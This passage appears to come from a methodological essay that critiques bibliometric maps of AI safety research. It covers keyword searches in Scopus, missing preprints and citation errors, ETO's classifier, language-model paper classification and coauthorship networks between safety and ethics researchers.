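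Two papers from 2018 are missing for similar reasons. "AI safety via debate" proposes that AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge, and "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" proposes combining solutions to easy problems to train systems on hard ones. The computer science bibliography dblp lists both as arXiv papers. They are recent enough for Scopus to include as preprints, but Azmi and colleagues report no preprints among their document types. Even if their data had included preprints, neither paper could have ranked highly without recorded citations.

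The query missed *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) because neither its title nor its abstract contains "AI safety" or "safe AI". Scopus does cover the proceedings of NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, and they supplied 17 of the 608 records. The paper describes training AI agents by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred, an approach that developers later used to train chatbots. Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026) ranks it 15th among that year's NeurIPS papers.

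The same is true of "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", a 2022 NeurIPS paper that applied this approach to large language models. Its abstract describes aligning models with what users want. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include it in a table of influential papers that they picked by citation count. Their query matched papers with any word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" alongside a term for AI.

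A database that covered preprints properly would therefore recover two of the five missing papers, and a broader query would recover two more. The fifth, "Supervising strong learners", needs both changes, because neither its title nor its abstract contains the search phrases.

Average citation counts also suggest that the collection misses a lot of influential work. According to ETO, a data project run by CSET, AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author averaged 48.1 citations. Among the ten countries with the most articles, India had the lowest average, at 13, about twice the 6.53 that Azmi and colleagues found. Missing papers explain only some of the gap in averages, because ETO uses different sources and clearly has a much broader definition of AI safety, with figures that imply about 56,000 articles worldwide.

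### Late, split and lost citations

Even a paper that is in the database can have a misleading count. The most obvious reason is that researchers have to find a new paper, use it and publish their own work before they add to its count. Papers from 2024 and 2025 make up 52% of the records that Azmi and colleagues collected but only one of the top 20. In the data that Rodrigues and colleagues gathered from a Portuguese university, papers from 2015 averaged 20.2 citations in Scopus, compared with 18.1 for those from 2018 and 7.4 for those from 2021.

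Databases then take time to add the citing papers. *MasterSet* (2026) compared the academic search engine Semantic Scholar with the official proceedings of four large AI conferences. Semantic Scholar lacked papers from every year tested, but far more were missing from 2024 and 2025, which the study attributes to indexing lag. The lag particularly affects papers on new topics, since most of the papers that cite them are also new.

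OpenAlex also often splits a paper's citations between records, because it keeps the preprint and the published version as separate works, each with its own count. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, give the example of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most large language models. It has 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex. Google Scholar's broader coverage explains some of the difference, but is very unlikely to explain a factor of 32.

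Adding the counts isn't always safe, though. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, describes a *Nature* article with 3,729 citations on its own record and 66,550 on a second record attributed to PubMed. The journal's website lists 3,473, so 3,729 seems about right. An analyst who kept the record with the higher count would have made the article look 18 times as influential.

Split counts may be a minor problem in fields where most important preprints reach a journal. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (2019) examined Scopus citations to arXiv papers that journals later published. Only 156,528 citations came before journal publication, compared with 15.9 million afterwards, and most of the later ones cited the published version. The study included only preprints that it could match to a published version in Scopus, so its result doesn't extend to papers that remain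 preprints, as several of the best-known AI safety papers have.

Databases can also count the same citation twice. If a preprint and its published version both cite an earlier paper, that paper may gain two citations from one piece of research. Waltman and van Eck, in *The preprint revolution* (2023), examined five databases and found that none removed these duplicates. Scopus left citations from preprints out of its statistics, which limits double counting but discards much of the evidence about which papers AI safety researchers use.

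Finally, some references never become citations because the software fails to match them to the right paper. Estimates of how often this happens vary:

- Scopus reports that its software finds 98.3% of the matches it should (its recall) and that 99.9% of the matches it makes are correct (its precision), according to *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020).
- *Accuracy of citation data in Web of Science and Scopus* (2019) found no citation link in Scopus for 1.2% of 84 million references that should have had one.
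- Rodrigues and colleagues compared lists of citing papers across Scopus, Web of Science and OpenAlex. They counted a citation as missing only if the database held the citing paper. For papers from 2021, an average of 6.5% of citations were missing in Scopus and 13.2% in Web of Science.

The estimates from Rodrigues and colleagues are higher partly because they average the percentage for each paper, so a paper with one recorded and one missing citation counts as 50%. Pooling all the citations to their 2021 papers gives 6.4% for Scopus and 9.0% for Web of Science, and these figures are more relevant to highly cited papers. At 6.4%, a paper with 104 citations would lose about seven, which is the gap between first and second place in the list by Azmi and colleagues. Unmatched references could therefore easily change the order of a most-cited list, but a paper with several hundred citations would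 still be recognizable as highly cited.

OpenAlex may lose more. For the same papers, it had 586 million references, while Web of Science and Scopus had about 725 million, according to the *OpenAlex* review. Some of this gap is deliberate, because OpenAlex lists only references to works it holds. But *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) checked a sample of incomplete reference lists by hand, and 39% of the missing references were to works OpenAlex did hold.

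### Which faults can analysts repair?

Defenders of citation sampling say analysts can address each of these faults by normalising citation counts for age, merging the versions of each paper and using open citation data.

Normalising for age corrects for much of the delay. If Azmi and colleagues had taken the top 10% of each year, they would have had about 20 papers from 2024 and 12 from 2025, instead of one and none. The ranking of the newest papers would still be unreliable, because the difference between one citation and three may be luck. The analyst also has to decide which field to compare a paper with, because an AI safety paper might be in the top 1% of all computer science but only the top 20% of machine learning. Normalising can also push irrelevant papers up the list, as the battery review shows.

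Merging versions of a paper combines their citation counts and removes duplicates. Waltman and van Eck recommend treating a preprint and its published version as one "publication family", and counting at most one citation from any family to another. Finding the families is difficult because some titles change. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) found that 66% of computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 were later published under the same title and 11% under a different one. Matching by title alone would miss about one in seven of the preprints that were later published. Merging also doesn't help with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which exists only as a preprint.

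Open citation data can help with that paper, because OpenAlex records citations to preprints, though its coverage of them is disputed. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) matched 98% of about 3.1 million preprints to OpenAlex records. But Miura (2025) estimated in a post to the OpenAlex user forum that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing, mostly from 2007 to 2021. The two results may come from different versions of the database. The gap Miura describes covers the years when researchers posted many of AI safety's founding papers, so an analyst should search for a few of them by title before trusting the ranking.

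Using several databases can also recover lost citations. Rodrigues and colleagues compared Web of Science with OpenAlex and found 696 citations missing from Web of Science. When they added Scopus, they found 1,075. Some of the increase came from having more papers to compare, and the two searches were at least four months apart, but they also found more missing citations per paper.

These repairs don't fix a query that is too narrow or lets in irrelevant papers. A broader query finds more relevant papers but many more irrelevant ones, so somebody has to read the results. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh rejected 86% of their candidates. Reading the results for a whole field is a lot of work, but checking a list of 20 papers would take a day or two and would have caught the battery review.

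Snowballing can find papers that a query misses. Christiano and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so an analyst who looked through the papers citing it would find theirs, even if its abstract did not match the query. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that their snowballing was not comprehensive and may have missed relevant work. Snowballing also requires a database that records citations to preprints, so an analyst who used only Scopus could not find the Christiano paper this way.

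## The case for classifying and clustering papers without author keywords

Analysts who map AI safety without author keywords group papers by the citations between them, train a classifier on labelled examples, or have a language model read each title and abstract. All three methods can handle preprints. But somebody still has to decide what counts as AI safety, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

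### Citation clusters

In 2022, CSET used citation clusters to study three areas of AI safety. Robustness researchers try to keep systems reliable in unusual conditions or under attack. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. In reward learning, a system learns its goal from people instead of following a formula its designers wrote.

CSET had already divided its corpus into clusters of papers linked by citations, so the task was to find the clusters about safety. The analysts began with a list of search terms for each area and then narrowed the clusters down:

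1. They listed every cluster in which at least 5% of the papers contained a search term and at least half were about AI. There were 42.
2. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster and dropped those on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records. This left 13.
3. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster, and dropped any in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

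The 5% threshold separates this method from an ordinary keyword search. If 50 papers in a cluster of 1,000 contain a search term, that is enough to bring the other 950 to the analysts' attention, including papers that discuss the same problem in different words.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% |
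| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 56% to 81% |

The largest of the eight clusters had 4,406 papers, nearly all on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. CSET suggested that the prestige of this topic might have led researchers to neglect related problems. Funders want this sort of conclusion from a map, and it didn't require author keywords.

The reward learning results are weaker. CSET gives two estimates of the relevant share for one cluster, 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix, and the stated margin of error of 10 percentage points doesn't explain the gap. Most of the papers were about robots that learn from people, and many seemed meant to make robots more responsive to individual users rather than safer. A citation shows that one paper drew on another, but two groups can use the same method for quite different reasons.

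The clusters also separated *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* from the technical research it called for. It was the second most cited work in a cluster on the future of AI, behind Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*. That cluster failed CSET's test because fewer than half of its papers were about AI. The analysts happened to notice the cluster and described it in an appendix, but anyone applying the steps mechanically would have missed the paper.

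Clusters change as new papers cite old ones, which makes them awkward for studying trends. CSET updated its map between the analysis and publication, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form, so the analysts had to list the closest match to each in the new map. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) adds that citation clusters don't correspond neatly to topics. Somebody also has to work out what each cluster is about, and CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), now uses a language model to write the titles and summaries. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its current clusters, a second check catches some but possibly not all invented content.

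### Training a classifier on labelled papers

A classifier sorts papers one at a time, so it doesn't matter whether relevant papers cite each other. But it needs labeled examples to learn from, and experts who could label them are expensive and often disagree. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2021), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, found a cheap source of labels on arXiv, where authors choose one or more subjects for each paper from a fixed list and editors review their choices.

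Dunham and colleagues counted a paper as AI if it had at least one of six arXiv subjects, including machine learning, computer vision and robotics. About 107,000 papers from 2010 to 2019 did. They trained SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict from a title and abstract whether a paper belonged to this group, and compared it with two methods that depend on lists of terms. The first searched for any of 100 terms that CSET had chosen by hand. The second was their version of an Elsevier method, based on 797 terms that Elsevier's experts had scored on a three-point scale. In this method, a program measures how many higher- and lower-scoring terms a title and abstract contain, and is trained to predict from those measurements whether the paper is about AI.

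The results below include F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a single score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for 100 terms | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Program using 797 scored terms | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| SciBERT classifier | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The search missed 57% of the papers whose authors had filed them under AI, and the longer list did little better. Elsevier had started with 800,000 candidate terms and asked outside experts to help choose, but they couldn't agree on a set that was both broad enough and specific to AI. CSET chose its search terms in 2019, and they worked best on papers from that year and progressively worse on older ones.

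This is good evidence that a classifier can beat a list of terms, but all three methods used words in titles and abstracts, so the test doesn't show how author keywords would have done. Also, Dunham and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on arXiv papers, but they wanted to use it on Web of Science. Web of Science doesn't have arXiv's labels, so they could only check that the results there were plausible. For example, the model for language research flagged 98% or 99% of the papers from three conferences on that subject.

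The approach still relies on authors to describe their own work. The arXiv subjects they choose are much like keywords from a controlled vocabulary, and the classifier extends these labels to papers whose authors never chose any. That works for robotics, which has its own arXiv subject, but AI safety doesn't have one, so ETO had to make its own labels.

### How ETO counts AI safety papers

ETO began by defining AI safety research as work that tries to make AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with minimal harmful side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, alignment and monitoring, as well as unwanted bias and some work on how people interact with AI. It leaves out most research on privacy, and public policy papers are less likely to qualify. Research agendas don't ordinarily count either, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably be excluded.

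According to ETO's *Documentation* for its merged corpus, staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. That is too few to train a good classifier directly, so they also wrote 83 rough rules for judging whether an article is about safety. A rule might check the abstract for a certain phrase. ETO kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as relevant. Software combined the rules' results into provisional labels for thousands more articles, and a simple statistical model learned from those labels.

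On hand-labelled articles, the finished classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. Roughly one in four of the articles it labels as AI safety is not about AI safety by ETO's own definition, and it misses about one in five that are. A better program might not improve much on this, because informed people disagree about which articles qualify. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first label only 75% of the time.

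The method also still depends partly on vocabulary. Of the 83 rules, 69 match particular words, patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year. ETO doesn't need author keywords, but its rules may miss a new topic whose name nobody has added to them.

ETO has published three sets of figures, in *The state of global AI safety research*, *Still a drop in the bucket* and the current version of its *Research Almanac*, an online dashboard last updated in August 2026.

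| Period | AI safety articles | With American authors | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 2% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | about 3% |

The total and the share of AI research in the last row were calculated from other ETO figures. The United States had 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles.

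Comparing one release with the next is risky. The American figures imply about 13,500 articles for 2018–2023 but fewer than 12,000 for 2019–2024. The number should have risen, because the later period replaces 2018 with 2024 and ETO reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Changes in the data, such as the more accurate information about authors' affiliations that ETO mentions, must explain most of the fall. Growth within one release is safer to use, and it differs greatly between countries. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese output grew by 365% and Indian output, from a much smaller base, by 1,481%.

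### Asking a language model

Writing and testing 83 rules takes a lot of work. The alternative is to give a language model a written definition and ask whether each paper fits it. For two other topics, Aiken and colleagues had a model summarise each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary. They still labelled some papers by hand to develop the prompts and test the results, but far fewer than they would have needed to train a classifier. Precision was 0.88 and recall was 1.0 for papers on developing language models, compared with 0.86 and 0.73 for papers on chips.

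A tracker released in 2026 applied this approach to AI safety. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine learning conferences. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- AI safety, in the sense of misalignment and risks from the most capable systems
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
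- ethics and fairness
- general work on capabilities

The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used similar methods on 69,290 papers from ten venues and found that the share of safety papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The venues were the tracker's three, the general AI conference AAAI, three conferences on language technology and three on the ethics of AI. Silva also excluded papers that treated safety as a side issue. A first pass kept 3,172 possible safety papers, and a second pass with a much longer prompt reduced them to 2,182.

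At first sight, the tracker's figures suggest much faster growth. But most of the difference comes from the years each covers:

| Year | Safety share, three conferences | Safety share, ten venues |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 8.3% | – |

Both studies show the sharpest change between 2023 and 2024, when the share more than doubled. But the studies are far from independent, since they use nearly the same four classes, both used DeepSeek models, and they share thousands of papers. Their agreement shows that the result is repeatable under one definition of safety, but it is much weaker evidence that the definition is a good one.

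### What the safety papers are about

Both studies also sorted the safety papers into topics. The tracker has 17 topics, and Silva uses the same 17 plus two more.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten venues, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 286 | 422 |
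| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model could do) | 9 | 2 |
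| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms (models given a flaw on purpose, for study) | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | – | 91 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | – | 13 |

Interpretability is the largest topic in both studies, but it seems to have become more prominent in the tracker and less prominent in Silva's data. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data, interpretability and the much smaller topic of monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025.

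Silva's rule for borderline cases may explain this. Silva counts robustness research as safety if it concerns language models or agents, but as reliability if it concerns narrow image models, as much of the early work did. If the tracker counted more of that work as safety, robustness would look larger and interpretability smaller in the early years. The tracker also had only 26 safety papers for 2020, and Silva's data had 34, so classifying a few papers differently could change the order.

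The tracker also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. It found links in five of the nine papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. Even allowing for the links the search missed, about 10% of affiliations by the tracker's own estimate, most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. A funder would want to know this, and author keywords could not have shown it.

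### Checking the model's labels

The tracker's prompts and the model's reasoning for every paper are public, so anyone can look for mistakes. But the announcement gives no figure for how often the labels match human judgement. Silva did more checking by having Gemma 4, a model from a different family, repeat both passes on samples of papers. When the samples were weighted to represent the whole collection, the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper should pass the first screen as safety or ethics research.

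On whether that concern was central enough for the paper to stay in the study, they agreed 85% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers passed, and two models that both say "yes" to most papers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce. Here p_e was about 0.72, so κ = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.46, which by the usual convention is only moderate. Silva points out that kappa can be too harsh when one answer dominates, and that another measure, Gwet's AC1, gives 0.79.

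One of the study's authors labelled the cases where the models differed, because agreement between models doesn't show that either is right. The author agreed with the study's model on 96 of the 131 disputed labels (73%), but on only 12 of 30 in the first screen. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped. This is partly by design, since the prompt told the model to keep doubtful papers and leave the second pass to remove them.

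The study's main gap is that nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so we don't know what share of its 2,182 safety papers a person would accept. Two people could fill this gap with little work by labelling a random sample of a few hundred papers without seeing the models' answers. ETO's classifier is less sophisticated, but its users know roughly how often it is wrong.

### Who writes papers with whom

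Author names offer another way to map a field without author keywords. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used them to measure how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They linked authors who had written a paper together and found that 83.1% of the links joined people within the same community.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of both fields. About 11,800 papers contained at least one of these terms. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to screen the titles and abstracts, eight papers at a time, and keep those whose main topic was safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers.

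They checked both steps by hand:

- **Search terms:** In a test on 225 papers, the terms caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. They also let in many unrelated ones, with false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, which is why the second step was necessary. The safety and ethics papers in this test came from the same surveys as the terms, so the terms would probably catch fewer papers elsewhere.
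- **Language model:** Two people reviewed 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with it on 109 and the other on 113. They agreed with each other on 111, so the model matched each person about as well as they matched each other. (The paper reports this last figure as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 111 out of 120 is 92.5%, so it seems to be simple agreement.)

The analysts used the language model to select papers and the term lists to assign each paper to a community. A paper's score was the number of safety terms it matched divided by the total number of terms it matched across both lists. Papers that scored 1 were labeled safety, those that scored 0 were labeled ethics, and those in between were labeled mixed. The safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "validation", while "transparency" is on the ethics list. A fairness paper that mentions validation would therefore count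 as mixed. These labels depend on vocabulary, as they do on a keyword map, but here the analysts chose the words.

The 83.1% also needs careful interpretation because the network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and just over half of them are mixed. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of links stay within their own community, compared with 68.2% among ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both, presumably because it leaves out links to mixed authors or treats those authors as a third community.

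Roytburg and Miller compared the network with versions in which they shuffled the labels at random, and the real one was significantly more divided. Their other measures are less clear. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, below the 21.5% expected by chance, but the share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%. The evidence supports a real tendency for researchers to work within their own community, though the paper's word "schism" seems too strong.

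### Does the prompt now define the field?

Critics can fairly say that these methods only move the problem to the analyst's definition of the field. If the prompt says that AI safety includes interpretability, the results will show a lot of interpretability research within AI safety. Silva accepts this and calls the definitions the study's main design decision.

Silva also measured how much the definition of safety matters, using 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified too. Silva's model put 81% of the papers they called ethics in the same class, but only 27% of the papers they called safety. It put 31% of those safety papers under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. Both studies used language models, but Roytburg and Miller followed an older, broader definition of safety that includes robustness and verification, while Silva followed the narrower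 one in AI companies' safety policies.

The definition of a class can also partly determine the result. Silva mainly wanted to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities in its abstract. But the prompt assigns most work on social bias to the ethics class, so some of this result follows from the instructions. Under ETO's definition, which includes unwanted bias, many of the same papers could count as safety research. Silva acknowledges the problem and adds measures that don't depend on the class, such as the words used for racial harm in abstracts. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm in terms of safety. This evidence is stronger, although it covers only papers that the first pass had kept as safety or ethics.

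The best reply to the critics is that every map depends on a definition of its field, and a prompt puts that definition in writing. The Scopus study with the most-cited list defined the field by two search phrases, and its results included a review of aircraft batteries. A reader who disagrees with a prompt can edit it and run it again. Silva's separate reliability class makes this easier, because anyone who prefers the broader definition can add those papers back.

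This reply works only if analysts try other definitions. The rise in safety's share of conference papers would be more convincing if it also appeared when the definition included robustness and when it included bias. The history of interpretability might well not hold under other definitions. Analysts should also label the papers with different models. Silva's models ran at a temperature setting of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in their answers, so the same prompt can give a borderline paper a different label on a second run.

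### Accepted papers leave out preprints too

The other serious objection is that the tracker, Silva, and Roytburg and Miller all leave out papers that exist only as preprints, which is the weakness these conference studies are supposed to fix. The tracker's three conferences accept 20% to 30% of submissions, and much safety work never goes to a conference. The tracker's announcement lists this as an important limitation and describes the results as a picture of how safety fits into mainstream AI research, rather than of the whole field.

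The omission matters most for anyone looking for neglected topics. The conference data include only nine papers on control in eight years, but they can't show whether the topic is neglected or its researchers prefer preprints and forum posts.

Roytburg and Miller give three reasons for leaving out arXiv. Preprints have not been peer reviewed, many would appear twice because their authors also submit them to conferences, and searching for every relevant preprint would be impractical. Excluding papers that lack peer review is reasonable in a study of established research communities, but a poor choice for a map of new topics. Analysts can at least partly solve the other two problems. ETO removes many duplicates by treating two records as the same article if they match on at least two of title, abstract, references and DOI, or on one of these plus the year or the authors' surnames. It then runs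 its classifier on the whole merged corpus, including arXiv.

So the conference studies leave out preprints because of the papers they chose, and the same prompts would work on any preprint with an abstract. The tracker's website already has an experimental trend line for arXiv. Coverage would still be incomplete, because about half of the articles in ETO's corpus have no abstract in any language and the newest papers are added with a delay. Someone would also have to collect company reports and forum posts separately before a classifier could sort them.

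## What keyword studies of AI safety did and found

Most keyword studies of AI cover its applications, such as healthcare and cybersecurity. Azmi and colleagues remark that very few have covered AI safety itself, but they cite neither of the other two studies described below, one from 2020 and one from 2025. The three studies give quite different pictures of the field. The choice of database explains some of the difference. The search terms explain more, and so do the record fields the terms had to match, which readers rarely check.

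### A field full of decision trees

In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wrote search queries for 11 areas, including interpretability, adversarial robustness, reward hacking, AI policy and value alignment. They adjusted the queries in Scopus until 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then ran the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar. The data date from January 2020 and cover papers from 1985 to 2019.

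This 90% "purity" is the same measure as precision. It is a high standard for such a vague subject, and they couldn't write a good query for some areas, such as verifiability. But they don't report how many papers they sampled or how they judged relevance. If they checked 50 papers and accepted 45, the true share could easily be from 79% to 96%. High precision also doesn't imply high recall, so the queries could still miss many relevant papers.

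Interpretability was the main source of growth. AI ethics, adversarial robustness and value alignment also grew strongly, while AI policy had hardly any papers before 2018. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) were small topics. Juric and colleagues suggest that some organisations were keeping such work private, and mention that MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, had decided not to publish most of its research.

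They also counted the tools and techniques that appeared most often as keywords. The most common was machine learning (3,052), followed by classification (2,089), deep learning (1,910), forecasting (1,289), feature extraction (1,112), decision trees (1,017), which sort cases through a series of simple questions, and fuzzy systems (929), which reason with degrees of truth such as "fairly hot". Genetic algorithms and knowledge-based systems were also on the list, but reinforcement learning was not, and few people who worked on AI safety in 2019 would have recognised the list as a description of their field.

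The five journals with the most technical papers were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access*, *Neurocomputing*, *Information Sciences* and *Applied Soft Computing*, with 1,039 papers between them. They publish many papers that apply machine learning to practical problems, such as predicting loan defaults or finding faults in machines. Researchers in this tradition often call decision trees and fuzzy rules "interpretable" because a person can follow the reasoning. The interpretability query required only "interpretable" or "interpretability" together with "artificial intelligence", so it could match such papers.

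Juric and colleagues ran every query except the one on privacy over all fields, which in Scopus include the reference list, so the search words didn't have to appear in a paper's title or abstract. For example, a paper on faulty gearboxes that called its model interpretable in the abstract and cited an article from the journal *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* would match the interpretability query, even if it didn't mention artificial intelligence anywhere else. A reviewer who sampled the results might reasonably accept this paper as relevant to interpretability, so the sample could reach 90% purity while containing little AI safety research.

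Other queries were much stricter. A paper counted towards value alignment only if it also contained "artificial" and "ethics", and towards interruptibility only if it contained "AI" and "risk". The first query would miss a technical paper on learning human preferences that never mentioned ethics. We can therefore learn little from the relative sizes of the topics. Growth within a topic is better evidence because the query stayed the same throughout. However, in a search of all fields, longer reference lists alone would produce some growth.

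Two of the paper's conclusions don't come from its keyword counts. Juric and colleagues write that fuzzy systems and knowledge-based systems seem to be becoming more popular, but the totals cover the whole period and can't show a trend. They also call value alignment the most important topic in the long term, which may be right but is their own judgement about advanced AI.

They acknowledge most of the study's limits: the queries may over- or underestimate some topics, the growing number of journals and conferences inflates the trends, and they did not read all the papers. They also say that much interesting work appears only as preprints or in blogs and their comments. Google Scholar includes many preprints, but they found its results uneven in quality and hard to explore. They don't separate their findings by database.

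### Azmi and colleagues' map

Azmi and colleagues came closer to the standard method. They used 608 Scopus records with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They standardised some variant names, then used VOSviewer with full counting to map keywords that occurred at least five times.

They say they kept only original, peer-reviewed work, but the 608 records include 15 conference reviews, eight notes, three editorials, a letter and an erratum. A conference review is a record for a whole volume of papers, so it might match because just one paper in it is about AI safety. These 28 records are less than 5% of the collection and probably didn't change the map much.

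The map has technical keywords such as "robustness", "adversarial attacks" and "cybersecurity", and a governance group that includes "ethics" and "responsible AI". Azmi and colleagues also describe strong links between "existential risk", "superintelligence" and "value alignment", which they interpret as a debate about long-term risk. This division is believable but hard to check, because they don't report how many clusters VOSviewer found, how many keywords passed the threshold or what resolution they used. Their text also discusses two keyword maps, but the article contains only one, and the links between the long-term risk keywords are on the missing map.

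They conclude that technical work dominates the field. Scopus classed 455 of the 608 records (75%) as computer science, compared with 77 each for social sciences and for arts and humanities. They give computer science as 40%, but that is its share of all subject labels, and a record can have several. They also say that less than 10% of cross-references connect technical and governance work, but don't explain how they measured this.

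Besides self-citations, they acknowledge that their search phrase was narrow, that they relied on Scopus, and that they may have missed important work on small topics. They don't mention any problem with the keywords themselves.

### Are these really author keywords?

Azmi and colleagues' list of the 20 most frequent "author keywords" includes "Human", with 32 occurrences, and "Article", with 26. Authors are unlikely to have chosen "Article" to describe their papers. The list also includes both "Reinforcement Learning" and "Reinforcement Learnings", and both "Machine Learning" and "Machine-learning".

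The most likely explanation is that index keywords got into the list. *Tip #50* shows the index terms on one Scopus record, for a study of smartphone-based counselling in pregnancy, including "Article" and "human". Those terms come from Emtree, a medical thesaurus. Scopus classed 40 of the 608 AI safety records as medicine, enough to account for the 32 with "Human" and the 26 with "Article".

The odd plural, "Reinforcement Learnings", is harder to explain, because few authors would write it and indexing as described in Elsevier's *How do Author keywords and Indexed keywords work?* would have merged it with the singular. However, Elsevier's longer *Content Coverage Guide* adds that for engineering, Scopus also displays "uncontrolled terms", which need not follow a standard vocabulary. Both odd forms could plausibly come from these terms.

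Indexing vocabularies do contain plurals like this. The entry for *Reinforcement Machine Learning* in DeCS, a medical thesaurus, lists "Deep Reinforcement Learnings" as an alternative term. This is only an analogy, and settling the question would require checking the Scopus records.

| Entry | Occurrences | Likely source | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 26 | Medical index term | Almost certain |
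| Human | 32 | Medical index term | Very likely |
| Reinforcement Learnings | 38 | Uncontrolled index term | Likely |
| Machine-learning | 32 | Uncontrolled index term | Likely |
| Learning Systems | 41 | Engineering index term | Plausible |
| Safety Engineering | 52 | Engineering index term, or authors | Unclear |

Azmi and colleagues could easily have used index keywords by mistake. They exported their records as a CSV file, the Scopus format that keeps author and index keywords in separate columns. VOSviewer lets the user analyse either kind or both together, and they don't say which option they chose. The CorText staff member who answered Quentin called index keywords "questionable", because they come from classifications that are as generic as possible and the tagging methods are often poorly defined.

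Juric and colleagues may have had the same problem. They refer only to "article keywords", and terms such as "Forecasting", "Feature Extraction" and "Knowledge Based Systems" look more like headings from an engineering index than keywords that thousands of authors chose separately.

### How much the mixing matters

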